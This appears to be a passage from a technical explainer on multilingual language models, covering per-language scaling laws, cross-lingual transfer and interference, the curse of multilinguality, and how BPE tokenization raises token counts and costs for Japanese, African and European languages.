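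The fitted constants differ much more between languages. The exponent for text is 0.64 for French and 0.26 for Swahili, so doubling the text removes 36% of the loss from limited text in French but only 16% in Swahili. These exponents are probably not stable properties of the languages. When Longpre and colleagues switched from a tokenizer made for one language to a multilingual one, the English exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.63 and the French one fell from 0.64 to 0.45. The fit for Swahili also has an *E* of zero, which would make Swahili perfectly predictable given enough text. The parallel curves are not strong evidence that languages benefit similarly from more text. In each language's fit, the exponents for model size and text are equal, so the best model size grows in proportion to the text however fast the loss falls.

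Scaling laws also call for caution more generally. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by one of the ATLAS researchers, reviews more than 50 papers on them and finds that seemingly minor choices in training and fitting can change the conclusions dramatically.

The Hindi and Swahili curves bend upward at the end, which fits with diminishing returns from repeating the same text. In a Google blog post on the study, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) link such bends to languages running out of new text. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A training run of 42 billion tokens in one language would go through the Hindi text about five times and the Swahili text about 55 times, but would cover less than 2% of the English text.

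Longpre and colleagues included Japanese in some experiments but published no constants for it. Developers should have much less need to repeat text in Japanese than in Hindi or Swahili. Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 2.5 was trained on 144 billion Japanese tokens, which is less than half the number of Japanese words in FineWeb2, so a developer could add a lot of Japanese text before repeating any.

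### From loss to test scores

A language's share of the training text predicts a model's loss in that language much better than it predicts the model's test scores. In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models on English, Dutch and Chinese text from Wikipedia as part of BabyLM, a challenge to train models on limited text. Each model had about 110 million parameters and a corpus of 100 million tokens, adjusted for the different number of bytes each language needs. One model was trained on equal amounts of the three languages. In the others, one language made up 50% to 90% of the text and the other two split the rest.

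They then compared each language's share with the models' scores in that language. For models tested without further training, a straight-line fit had an R² of 0.50 for English and Dutch and 0.52 for Chinese. About half the variation in scores was therefore either unrelated to share or related to it nonlinearly. After the researchers trained the models further on specific tasks, R² fell to 0.37 for English and Dutch and 0.14 for Chinese.

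The order of the text explains some of the rest. For each unequal mixture, Hwang and colleagues trained one model on all the text shuffled together and another first on the main language alone and then on equal amounts of all three languages. Both models saw the same text the same number of times, but the shuffled version had the higher average score in all 15 comparisons. With 80% English and 10% Dutch, the average Dutch score was 46.6 for the shuffled version and 40.8 for the version that began with English.

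Other differences may be noise, because Hwang and colleagues trained only one model for each setting and built a new tokenizer for each mixture. The best mixture, with 60% Dutch, averaged 46.67 across the three languages, compared with 46.23 for equal shares, a gap that could easily disappear in a second run. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the R² values may not apply to large ones.

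Kudugunta points out that loss and accuracy do not necessarily move together, and calls predicting task performance an important open problem. This is partly because loss is averaged over every token, while a test question may depend on one. If a model learns a fact and raises its probability for the correct name in a 1,000-token article from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only about 0.002. Predicting every Japanese particle slightly better could lower the loss much more without helping the model answer factual questions.

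Multiple-choice tests add a threshold, because the model gets a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, the model's error on the correct option falls sharply but its score does not change. If the probability then rises to 0.36, the error falls only a little more, but the model gets the point.

When an answer is long, a small fall in loss can instead produce a large gain in accuracy. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, all of which must be right, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. At 90% per token, it gets the whole answer right about 12% of the time, compared with 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. The average loss on those tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.051 and then to 0.010. A small difference in loss between two languages can therefore mean a large difference in accuracy on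 a task that needs a long exact answer, but almost none on a task that needs a single choice.

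## What languages gain and lose by sharing one model

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so training on one language changes its predictions in the others. This effect is called cross-lingual transfer if the predictions improve and interference if they get worse. In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of accuracy per language when a model of fixed size is trained on more languages.

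### Why another language can help or hurt

Languages with the same script often share tokens, so a model can reuse what it learned about a token in one language when it processes another. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, both have the words "animal" and "hospital". Similar structure can help even without shared tokens. Korean puts the verb last and marks nouns with particles, as Japanese does, so training on Korean text can help a model predict a Japanese verb from its object. Facts can also carry over. A model trained on English text about cats drinking milk may predict 牛乳 (milk) better in a Japanese sentence about what a cat drinks.

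The usual explanation for interference is limited capacity. Languages share many of a model's parameters, but each also needs some of its own, and *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) notes that adding languages can use up the capacity for these. Interference can also come from shared tokens. The characters 大丈夫 mean "all right" in Japanese but "a real man" in Chinese, so the model has to learn both meanings and work out which one applies.

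Accuracy can also fall because each language gets less text when the total amount of training is fixed. Many experiments do not separate this loss from the loss caused by sharing parameters.

In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin and Sulem (2026) trained very small models on 2.5 million tokens of Wikipedia, either all in one language or half in French and half in English. On a French test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model called BabyBERTa scored 37.9 when trained only on French and 61.7 when trained on both languages, even though the bilingual version saw half as much French.

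Transfer probably explains little of that gain. The test has three possible answers, so a score of 37.9 is close to chance, and BabyBERTa seems to have barely learned the task after training on French alone. RoBERTa, another small model trained on the same French text, scored 65.5 and rose only to 66.1 with English. In English, BabyBERTa's reading comprehension score fell from 45.6 to 34.7 when French replaced half the training text.

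### Measuring transfer between two languages

Longpre and colleagues measured how much one language helps another with a bilingual transfer score. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language and recorded its loss. Then they trained a second model of the same size on equal amounts of the target language and another language, the source, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. Their formula simplifies to

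$$\text{BTS}_{s\to t} = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

where *d*<sub>mono</sub> is the 42 billion tokens of the first model and *d*<sub>bi</sub> is the number of tokens, in both languages together, that the second model needed.

| Tokens the bilingual model needs (billions) | Of these, in the target language | Score | Effect of the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 31.5 | +0.5 | Helps |
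| 84 | 42 | 0 | None |
| 105 | 52.5 | −0.5 | Hurts |

A positive score means that training on the source language reduces the amount of target-language text a model needs, but not necessarily the amount of computing. In the first row, the bilingual model still processes 50% more tokens than the model trained on one language. The score is therefore most useful to developers who are short of text in the target language.

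The full matrix has 1,444 scores, one for each combination of source and target among 38 languages. Training a model for every pair would have been very expensive, so Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 scores directly, using ten languages with medium or large amounts of text. For the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. They then used a statistical model to estimate the transfer scores from these changes. It explained 85% of the variation in measured pairs that had not been used to fit it. Its estimates may be less accurate for languages with little text, because all the measured pairs came from the ten languages with more.

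In a 30-language version of the matrix, English is among the five best sources for 19 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Longpre and colleagues suggest in a Google blog post that English, French and Spanish help many other languages because their web text is plentiful, varied and of good quality. Many of the best sources are close relatives of the target. Norwegian gets the most help from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew.

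Even one of the best source languages can do some harm, because the average score is negative, at −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. On the table's scale, these scores mean that the bilingual model needed about 47 and 50 billion tokens of the target language, respectively, instead of 42 billion. English may therefore be only the least harmful source for some of its 19 targets.

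Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script or a language family improves transfer, and that script has the stronger effect. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) reanalysed 24 of the languages and found that their grammatical and other structural features alone could predict transfer. But the ranking of the best sources also depended on script and the amount of text available. English may rank highly partly because so much English text is available, and a language with similar grammar but less text might help less.

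The advantage of a shared script may come largely from shared tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images of text and have no tokenizer. Adding languages in a familiar script reduced performance in the original languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts. However, the experiment measured the effect of adding several languages, not transfer between two.

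Transfer is often one-sided. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11, so how much one language helps another barely predicts how much the second helps the first. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian. The scores for Chinese and Persian differ much more by direction.

Larger models transfer more effectively between languages, and language pairs that interfere with each other in small models interfere less in larger ones. Longer training does not remove the interference. English text hurts performance in Chinese from early in training, and the gap between this pair and a helpful one, such as Spanish and Portuguese, stays about the same as training continues.

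*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) found a similar pattern while keeping the amount of target-language text equal. Adding English helped French most, made little difference to German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese. This pattern held with all four tokenizers tested. Tokenizers that divided the vocabulary more fairly made the model's internal representations of the two languages more alike, but did not increase transfer. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence that one language is helping another.

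### Transfer to and from Japanese

MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) provides transfer scores between languages as a data file. The Japanese row shows how much each language helps Japanese, and the Japanese column shows how much Japanese helps each of the others. Japanese was one of the ten languages that Longpre and colleagues chose to measure directly, so its scores with the other nine should be more reliable than most of the matrix.

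English may help Japanese less than it helps French, because Japanese and English have different scripts and belong to different families, and English hurt Chinese in both studies. Chinese shares many characters with Japanese, but its grammar is very different. Korean grammar is much closer to Japanese grammar, but modern Korean text rarely uses Chinese characters.

Japanese does well as the source language in a different kind of transfer, where a model learns a task from labelled examples in one language and then performs it in another. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) trained four models to classify the sentences of research papers, and Japanese and English were consistently strong sources. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.642 out of 1 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, and 0.451 in the reverse direction. The researchers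 think the difference probably reflects how well the model already handles each language. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether Japanese web text improves a model's Chinese in pretraining.

Language models do not easily transfer new facts between Japanese and English. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025) trained models on medical text and found limited transfer when all the text was in one language. The study then added texts that served only to link English with Japanese and contained no new medical knowledge, to test which kinds of linking text would help a model use facts from English in Japanese.

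### A law for adding languages

Longpre and colleagues also fitted a law for what happens as a developer adds languages. They trained models on up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of training in each:

$$L = E + K^{\phi}\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + K^{\psi}\,\frac{B}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

Here *K* is the number of languages and *D<sub>t</sub>* is the number of training tokens in each. The formula follows the standard law, except that the number of languages affects both the loss from limited model size, through *K*<sup>φ</sup>, and the loss from limited text, through *K*<sup>ψ</sup>.

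Adding languages increases the loss from limited model size (the fitted exponent φ is 0.11) but reduces the loss from limited text through transfer (ψ is −0.04). With four times as many languages, the same model size and the same amount of text per language, the loss from limited model size rises by about 16% (4<sup>0.11</sup> = 1.16) and the loss from limited text falls by about 5% (4<sup>−0.04</sup> = 0.95).

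A developer who multiplies the number of languages by *r* can keep the loss in each language unchanged by enlarging the model and training it on more text in total. The approach that takes the least compute is to multiply the parameters by *r*<sup>φ/α</sup> and the total tokens by *r*<sup>1+ψ/β</sup>. The table gives the results for two and four times as many languages and extends the calculation to ten times as many.

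| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 17% fewer | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 32% fewer | 3.84 times |
| 10 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times | 47% fewer | 9.3 times |

Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 10 languages with 100 billion tokens each, or 1 trillion in total. To cover 40 languages just as well, the developer would need about 2.8 billion parameters and 2.74 trillion tokens, which is only about 68 billion tokens per language.

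Sharing a model saves much more text than computation. Covering 40 languages with four separate models of the original kind would take four times the original model's computation, compared with 3.84 times for the single larger model. The saving in text matters most for languages that have little of it, and English gains less. When Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual training with training on one language, English needed the most extra computation to reach a given loss.

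The law gives an average for evenly sampled languages, so it doesn't show which languages to add. It also doesn't account for repeated text. The mixture with 50 languages included Bambara, so equal sampling would have meant repeating a very small corpus many times. Some of the apparent harm from adding languages may come from this repetition.

### The amount of text and its share

A language's share of the training text can fall even if the amount of text in that language stays the same. To separate the effects of share and amount, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the English share in two ways. In the first, every model trained on 100 billion tokens in total, so more English meant less text in the other languages. In the second, the non-English text stayed at 90 billion tokens, and English was added to it.

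| English share | Other languages' tokens, fixed total budget | Effect on their loss | Other languages' tokens, fixed multilingual budget | Effect on their loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 billion | Little change | 90 billion | Little change |
| 60% | 40 billion | Worse | 90 billion | Little change |

When the total amount of training text was fixed, the other languages' loss was fairly stable until English reached about 40% of the text, and it was higher once English made up half or more. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, even 60% English did no noticeable harm. English had the same share in both cases, so the harm probably came from having less text in the other languages.

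Test scores in the other languages did not fall in either experiment, even where loss rose, though the tests may have been too coarse to detect the change. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about having enough good text in each language than about reducing the English share.

This makes the small Japanese shares in many models less worrying. By Takase and Honda's estimate, Japanese made up less than 1% of Qwen 2.5's training text, but that was still more text than Foroutan and colleagues used for all their non-English languages combined. However, Foroutan and colleagues did not test whether a language is unaffected at such a small share.

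### Pivot languages and the order of training

A pivot language is a language with plenty of text, which developers include in training partly to help languages with less. In earlier work, He and colleagues grouped languages by family because they expected little transfer between families. Foroutan and colleagues tested whether a pivot from the same family works better than English. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on a mostly Slavic group of languages and on a group written in Cyrillic, using English, Russian or both as pivots.

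English and Russian worked about equally well as pivots when the pivot made up at most half of the text. At 60% or more, which left little text for the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English helps because its text is more varied, and Russian because it is more similar to the other languages. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not include a pivot that was both unrelated to the other languages and limited in variety.

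Foroutan and colleagues and the ATLAS study both found that English is widely useful and that similarity between languages helps. They differ mainly in how much similarity matters, and Foroutan and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how much text the target language has. Japanese has no close relative with much text, so developers cannot choose a pivot for it as they can choose Russian for Ukrainian.

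Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether the order in which languages are introduced affects their 3-billion-parameter models. Some models began with English alone, some with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and some with all the languages at once. Whenever new languages were added, the loss temporarily rose in the languages already being trained. By the end, the average loss in the smaller languages was about the same for every order. Results in English were better when it came first, but only because those models were trained on more English in total. Hwang and colleagues had found that starting with one language made their much smaller models worse, so neither study supports introducing languages in stages.

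### Whether the number of languages matters

Adding languages did little harm to English when Foroutan and colleagues compared natural shares with temperature sampling. They trained models with 3 billion parameters and kept the amount of English text constant as they raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With natural shares, the English loss was 2.678 at both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

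The English test scores are harder to explain. With 25 other languages, the average was 50.1 with natural shares and 43.2 with temperature sampling, although the English losses were almost identical. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the higher score to German and French, which get more text under natural shares. But if these languages had improved the model's English that much, its English loss should probably have been lower too.

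In another set of runs, they kept the amount of text in the existing languages fixed as they added new languages. Loss again stayed stable with natural shares and rose less than before with temperature sampling. They conclude that the curse comes from limited capacity and noisy text from small languages much more than from the number of languages.

This seems to contradict both ATLAS and an earlier study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who trained models on 250 languages in 2024 and found that the curse was worst in small models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments.

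| | Chang and colleagues | ATLAS law for adding languages | Foroutan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 45 million parameters | 8 billion | 3 billion |
| Languages | 250 | Up to 50 | Up to 400, plus English |
| Sampling | Varied | Equal | Natural shares or temperature sampling |

Model size probably explains most of the difference from Chang and colleagues' results. Using the ATLAS constants for English, the loss due to limited size is about 0.35 for a model with 45 million parameters and 0.06 for one with 3 billion. If adding languages raises this part of the loss by the same percentage in both models, the increase is almost six times as large in the smaller one.

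Differences in how languages are sampled explain much of the gap with ATLAS. When languages are sampled in proportion to their available text, most of those added after the first 25 contribute very little, so a model with 400 languages trains on almost the same mixture as one with 25. Equal sampling gives each new language as much training as English. Temperature sampling falls between these two methods, and Foroutan and colleagues measured an intermediate amount of harm when using it.

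The studies also used different comparisons. Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models with models trained on one language, while the smallest set of languages Foroutan and colleagues tested was 25 plus English. Their results would therefore miss any harm from going from one language to 26. They also reported a weighted average loss for groups of languages, which can hide a large change in a language that counts for little in the average.

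Studies still disagree on whether adding languages does harm when the existing ones keep all their text. Foroutan and colleagues found almost no harm when languages had their natural shares of the text, while the ATLAS law predicts a small loss in performance if the model is not enlarged. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* supports the law on this point. Its models got worse on all five tests as languages were added, even though the text and computation for each language stayed fixed. A larger model recovered the losses and had the best score on every test.

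Narrow tasks can show a much larger effect. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that convert informal spellings into standard ones. On average, accuracy in a language peaked when the model covered only two or three languages. With 12 languages, accuracy had fallen by about 40% when the total amount of data was allowed to grow and by about 52% when the total was fixed. More data did not eliminate the loss, but the experiment could not show whether limited capacity or interference caused it.

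Despite these losses, a single model may still be able to serve many languages well. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) argues mathematically that a model's internal representations can accommodate more languages without a prohibitive increase in capacity. The argument concerns only how those representations can be arranged. Ordinary training may not find such an arrangement, and the model may still predict text better in some languages than in others.

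## How text is split into tokens, and what that costs

A multilingual model normally uses the same tokenizer and parameters for all its languages. The tokenizer may split a text in one language into several times as many tokens as its translation in another. The extra tokens make the model slower and more expensive to use, but it is much less clear that they make it less accurate.

### Byte-pair encoding

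Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and nearly every Japanese character takes three. For example, 犬 (*inu*, "dog") is the three bytes E7, 8A and AC in hexadecimal.

Most language models use some form of byte-pair encoding (BPE). The common byte-level form starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

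Suppose the sample contains "dog" six times, "fog" three times, "dot" twice and 犬 once. The table shows the order in which BPE joins the pairs. When two pairs are equally common, BPE joins the one that comes first in the word.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + g | 9 | og |
| 2 | d + og | 6 | dog |
| 3 | f + og | 3 | fog |
| 4 | d + o | 2 | do |
| 5 | do + t | 2 | dot |
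| 6 | E7 + 8A | 1 | E7 8A |
| 7 | E7 8A + AC | 1 | 犬 |

If the developer stops after three steps, "dog" is one token and 犬 is still three. This is only because 犬 is rare in the sample. If it had appeared ten times, BPE would have joined its bytes in the first two steps. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so "frog" becomes f, r and og.

The 2023 blog post *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?* found the same result in GPT-4's tokenizer, which has about 100,000 tokens. The tokenizer turns "dog" into one token and 犬 into three, one for each byte, so the sample probably had very little Japanese compared with English. The Lord's Prayer took 142 tokens in Japanese, about 2.1 times the 68 it took in English. The English version dates from 1559, and its old spellings probably raised its token count, so a modern version might show a larger gap.

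Newer tokenizers split Japanese into larger pieces. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, averaged 0.7 Japanese characters per token. Several newer tokenizers averaged 1.3 to 1.7. At that rate, many tokens must cover two or more characters, and a common character such as 犬 probably needs only one token.

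### Fertility and why it misleads for Japanese

The usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits a language is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. A fertility of 1 means every word is a single token.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, works poorly for Japanese because researchers often count words by the spaces between them. By that method, 猫が牛乳を飲んだ。 ("The cat drank milk.") is one word, while the English sentence is four. Suppose a tokenizer splits the Japanese into eight tokens and the English into five. Fertility is then 8 for Japanese and 1.25 for English, a ratio of 6.4, although the Japanese sentence takes only 1.6 times as many tokens.

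This problem inflates a figure in *TokLens*. GPT-2's tokenizer produced 91.1 tokens per "word" in Japanese and 1.63 in English, 56 times as many. The paper's abstract contrasts this with a gap of under 4 times for newer tokenizers, but that figure counts tokens per character, not per word. The table gives both measures.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tokens per "word", Japanese relative to English | Tokens per character, Japanese relative to English |
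|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 56 times | 8.8 times |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 47 times | 5.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 29 times | 4.4 times |
| Qwen 2.5 | 152,000 | 28 times | 4.2 times |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 26 times | 3.7 times |

Newer tokenizers have therefore roughly halved the gap on either measure, which is a much smaller improvement than a fall from 56 to 4.

Comparing tokens per character also exaggerates the gap, because Japanese needs fewer characters for the same content. The sentence about the cat has 9 characters in Japanese and 19 in English, counting spaces and full stops. At Gemma 2's ratio of 3.7, the Japanese version would take about 1.8 times as many tokens as the English one, and at GPT-2's ratio, about 4.2 times as many. One short sentence is only a rough guide, but it shows that the figures in both columns can be far from the difference a user would notice.

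The fairest way to compare tokenization in two languages is to count the total tokens each uses for the same content. This requires parallel text, but it doesn't require defining what counts as a word.

### Recent tokenizers

Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, so detailed measurements cover other models. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured 11 tokenizers on parallel text in 19 African languages. The table gives tokens per word relative to English for four of them. N'Ko is a West African alphabet used for Bambara and related languages.

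| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |
| Average of all 19 | 3.31 | 2.70 | 2.46 | 2.38 |

Every language had a higher fertility than English with every tokenizer. Script made the largest difference. With GPT-5's tokenizer, fertility was 1.98 times the English figure for Bambara in Latin letters and 8.92 times for N'Ko. Amharic also has its own script, and its fertility varied greatly between tokenizers.

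Somide treats these ratios as the extra tokens that speakers need for the same meaning, but this is only true if both languages use the same number of words. Zulu uses one long word where English uses several. Its ratio with GPT-5's tokenizer is 2.26, but if a Zulu translation had 70% as many words as the English original, it would need only about 1.6 times as many tokens. Somide acknowledges that word counts are a poor measure for such languages.

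European languages differ less. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) averaged results from six tokenizers on parallel text and found 1.23 tokens per word in English, 1.52 in French, 2.25 in Polish and about 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. The choice of tokenizer can matter as much as the language. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4's tokenizer and 5.73 with Qwen 3's.

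The widest comparison, by a research coalition on fairness between languages, covers 200 languages. It found that one model used up to 17 times as many tokens for some languages as for others, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. The coalition also found that a small language can do well if it resembles larger ones. For example, Asturian, a language of northern Spain, benefits from its Latin script and from the web text of Italian and other related languages.

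### Whether finer splitting lowers accuracy

A model could plausibly do worse in a language whose words its tokenizer splits into many pieces, because it has to combine the pieces before it can use a word's meaning. A billion training tokens also contain less content in that language, so the language's share of training tokens overstates how much the model can learn from it.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, looked for this effect in ten models, using a multiple-choice test in 16 African languages. For each model and each of five subjects, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility, the average number of tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards. Of these slopes, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correcting for multiple tests. The steepest was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where accuracy was 18.5 percentage points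 lower for each extra token per word.

In the 24 significant cases, fertility explained 24% to 52% of the variation in accuracy. In 14 of the 50 cases, it explained less than 10%. Even the 52% is weak evidence, because it comes from Aya 23 in elementary mathematics. That model averaged 25.8% across the African languages, barely above chance.

Somide compared fertility with GPT-4o's average score on three tests in 15 African languages and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.04). The table gives four examples.

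| Language | Tokens per word relative to English | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 63.6 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0 |

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lundin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and its accuracy was significantly related to fertility in only one of the five subjects, and in none after the correction.

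GPT-4's results in Greek and Japanese agree with Somide's. According to *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?*, the Lord's Prayer takes about six times as many tokens in Greek as in English, far more than in Japanese. Yet OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 81.4% in Greek on a general knowledge test, against 79.9% in Japanese and 85.5% in English. The Greek and Japanese tests were machine translations, so the 1.5-point difference between them means little, but Greek clearly did not score far below Japanese despite being split into more tokens.

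When languages with high fertility also have low accuracy, a shortage of text can explain both. If the tokenizer's sample contains little of a language, BPE creates few tokens for it and fertility is high. If the model's training data also contains little of that language, accuracy is low. Fertility and accuracy would then be correlated even if splitting words into more tokens did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

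Wolof and Amharic are exceptions to this pattern. Wolof uses the Latin alphabet, so a tokenizer can reuse pieces that it built from English and French. This keeps Wolof's fertility low, but the model still has little Wolof text to learn from. The tokenizer can't reuse those pieces for Amharic, although Somide suggests that models are trained on a fair amount of Amharic news and religious writing.

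*TokLens* provides the strongest statistical case that tokenization matters. Chiu compared seven models in 11 languages on a difficult multiple-choice test. The best predictor of scores was the share of words that the tokenizer keeps as a single token. After controlling for model size, scores were about 5.7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in this share. The relationship held without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, whose words are hard to count. Fertility was not a significant predictor in the main analysis. In English alone, no tokenizer measure predicted scores across 22 models, but the tokenizers all handled English about equally well.

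Chiu tried to control for training data by using the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, which reduced the 5.7 points to 4.3. But article counts are a poor substitute for the actual mix of training text, because they don't show, for example, how much more Chinese text Alibaba used than Google did.

Chiu also studied five sizes of Qwen 2.5. A model with ten times as many parameters scored 34.9 points higher in English but only 25.8 points higher in Hindi, and languages with more single-token words generally gained more. All five models had the same tokenizer and training mixture, so this comparison cannot show how a better tokenizer would have changed the Hindi scores.

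The best way to test a tokenizer's effect is to train models that differ only in their tokenizer, as Mehdi Ali and colleagues did in 2024 with 24 models of 2.6 billion parameters each. An English-centred tokenizer severely reduced the accuracy of models trained on several European languages and raised training costs by up to 68%. In English, the choice of tokenizer made little difference. These results don't show that every difference in fertility matters.

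Another possible explanation is word structure. Turkish builds long words by adding one ending after another, and language models tend to predict such languages less well than English. One suspected cause was that tokenizers fail to split these words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts. In *Why Do Language Models Perform Worse for Morphologically Complex Languages?* (2025), Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen found no evidence for this, and only some evidence that how compactly a tokenizer represents a language affects performance.

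The gap shrank most when they compared models trained on equivalent amounts of text, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. They concluded that the amount of data explains the gap and that complex words are not inherently harder for a model to learn.

Ovcharov finds that the tokenizers that use the most tokens per word cut Ukrainian words in odd places. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits відповідальність ("responsibility") into four pieces, most of them recognisable parts of the word, while Qwen 3's splits it into nine, several of them single letters. These examples show only how the tokenizers differ. Based on Arnett and Bergen's results, where the cuts fall probably matters less than how much Ukrainian text is used in training.

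### What twice as many tokens cost

The effects on the user are more certain. Developers usually charge by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time, so text that takes more tokens usually costs more and takes longer to write. It also fills more of the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

The table compares the same exchange in English and in a language that needs twice as many tokens. It assumes the prices in Lundin and colleagues' example for GPT-4o ($5 per million tokens read and $20 per million written), a speed of 50 tokens per second and a context window of 128,000 tokens.

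| | English | Twice as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Answer | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Price | 1.5 cents | 3 cents |
| Time to write the answer | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Exchanges that fit in the context window | 85 | 42 |

Extra tokens in a question cause a less noticeable delay before the answer starts, because a model can process them in parallel. The context window also holds less text when that text takes more tokens, so the model loses access to the earlier parts of long documents or conversations sooner.

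Somide estimated annual bills for a service that handles a million requests a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the service would cost about $183,000 in English and $1,345,000 in Amharic. With Gemma 4, it would cost about $20,000 and $49,500. The Amharic bill falls by a factor of 27. Gemma's lower prices account for a factor of about nine, and its tokenizer accounts for the other factor of three. Somide assumes 1,000 words in every language, so the Amharic figures are too high if Amharic needs fewer words than English to say the same thing.

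Training costs also rise with the number of tokens, probably roughly in proportion. Developers train on stretches of text with a fixed number of tokens, so doubling the tokens doubles the number of stretches. Lundin and colleagues calculate that it quadruples the cost, because one part of the model compares every token with every other, but that would require each stretch to double in length.

The energy a model uses to write an answer also grows with the number of tokens, since it repeats much the same computation for each one. This matters because running a model accounts for as much as 90% of its lifetime energy use, according to estimates cited in *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language models for the Global South. An answer in a language that needs twice as many tokens may not use exactly twice the energy, because the energy per token depends on the hardware and on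 how many requests it handles at once.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a larger vocabulary. Meta expanded its tokenizer's vocabulary from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4, and trained the newer model on ten times as many multilingual tokens. In Somide's measurements, the average fertility of Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24 times the English figure.

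A larger vocabulary helps a language only if the new tokens cover its script. Gemma 4's tokenizer has 262,000 tokens but does no better on N'Ko than most others, while Qwen 3's has only 152,000 and reduces the N'Ko ratio to 5.96. Somide suggests that adding 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for African languages could bring the ratio down to 2 or 3, but has not tested this.

A larger vocabulary also makes a model bigger, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. If each list has 4,000 numbers, another 100,000 tokens add 400 million parameters. That is a small increase for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters but a large one for a model with a billion.

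Developers can instead divide the same vocabulary more fairly among languages. Ovcharov cites 2021 work by Zheng and colleagues in which reallocating the vocabulary lowered fertility by 15% to 30% in poorly served languages. In 2025, Foroutan and a different group of co-authors proposed parity-aware BPE, which changes the BPE rule itself. At each step, it finds the language that needs the most tokens for the same content, then joins the most useful pair in that language.

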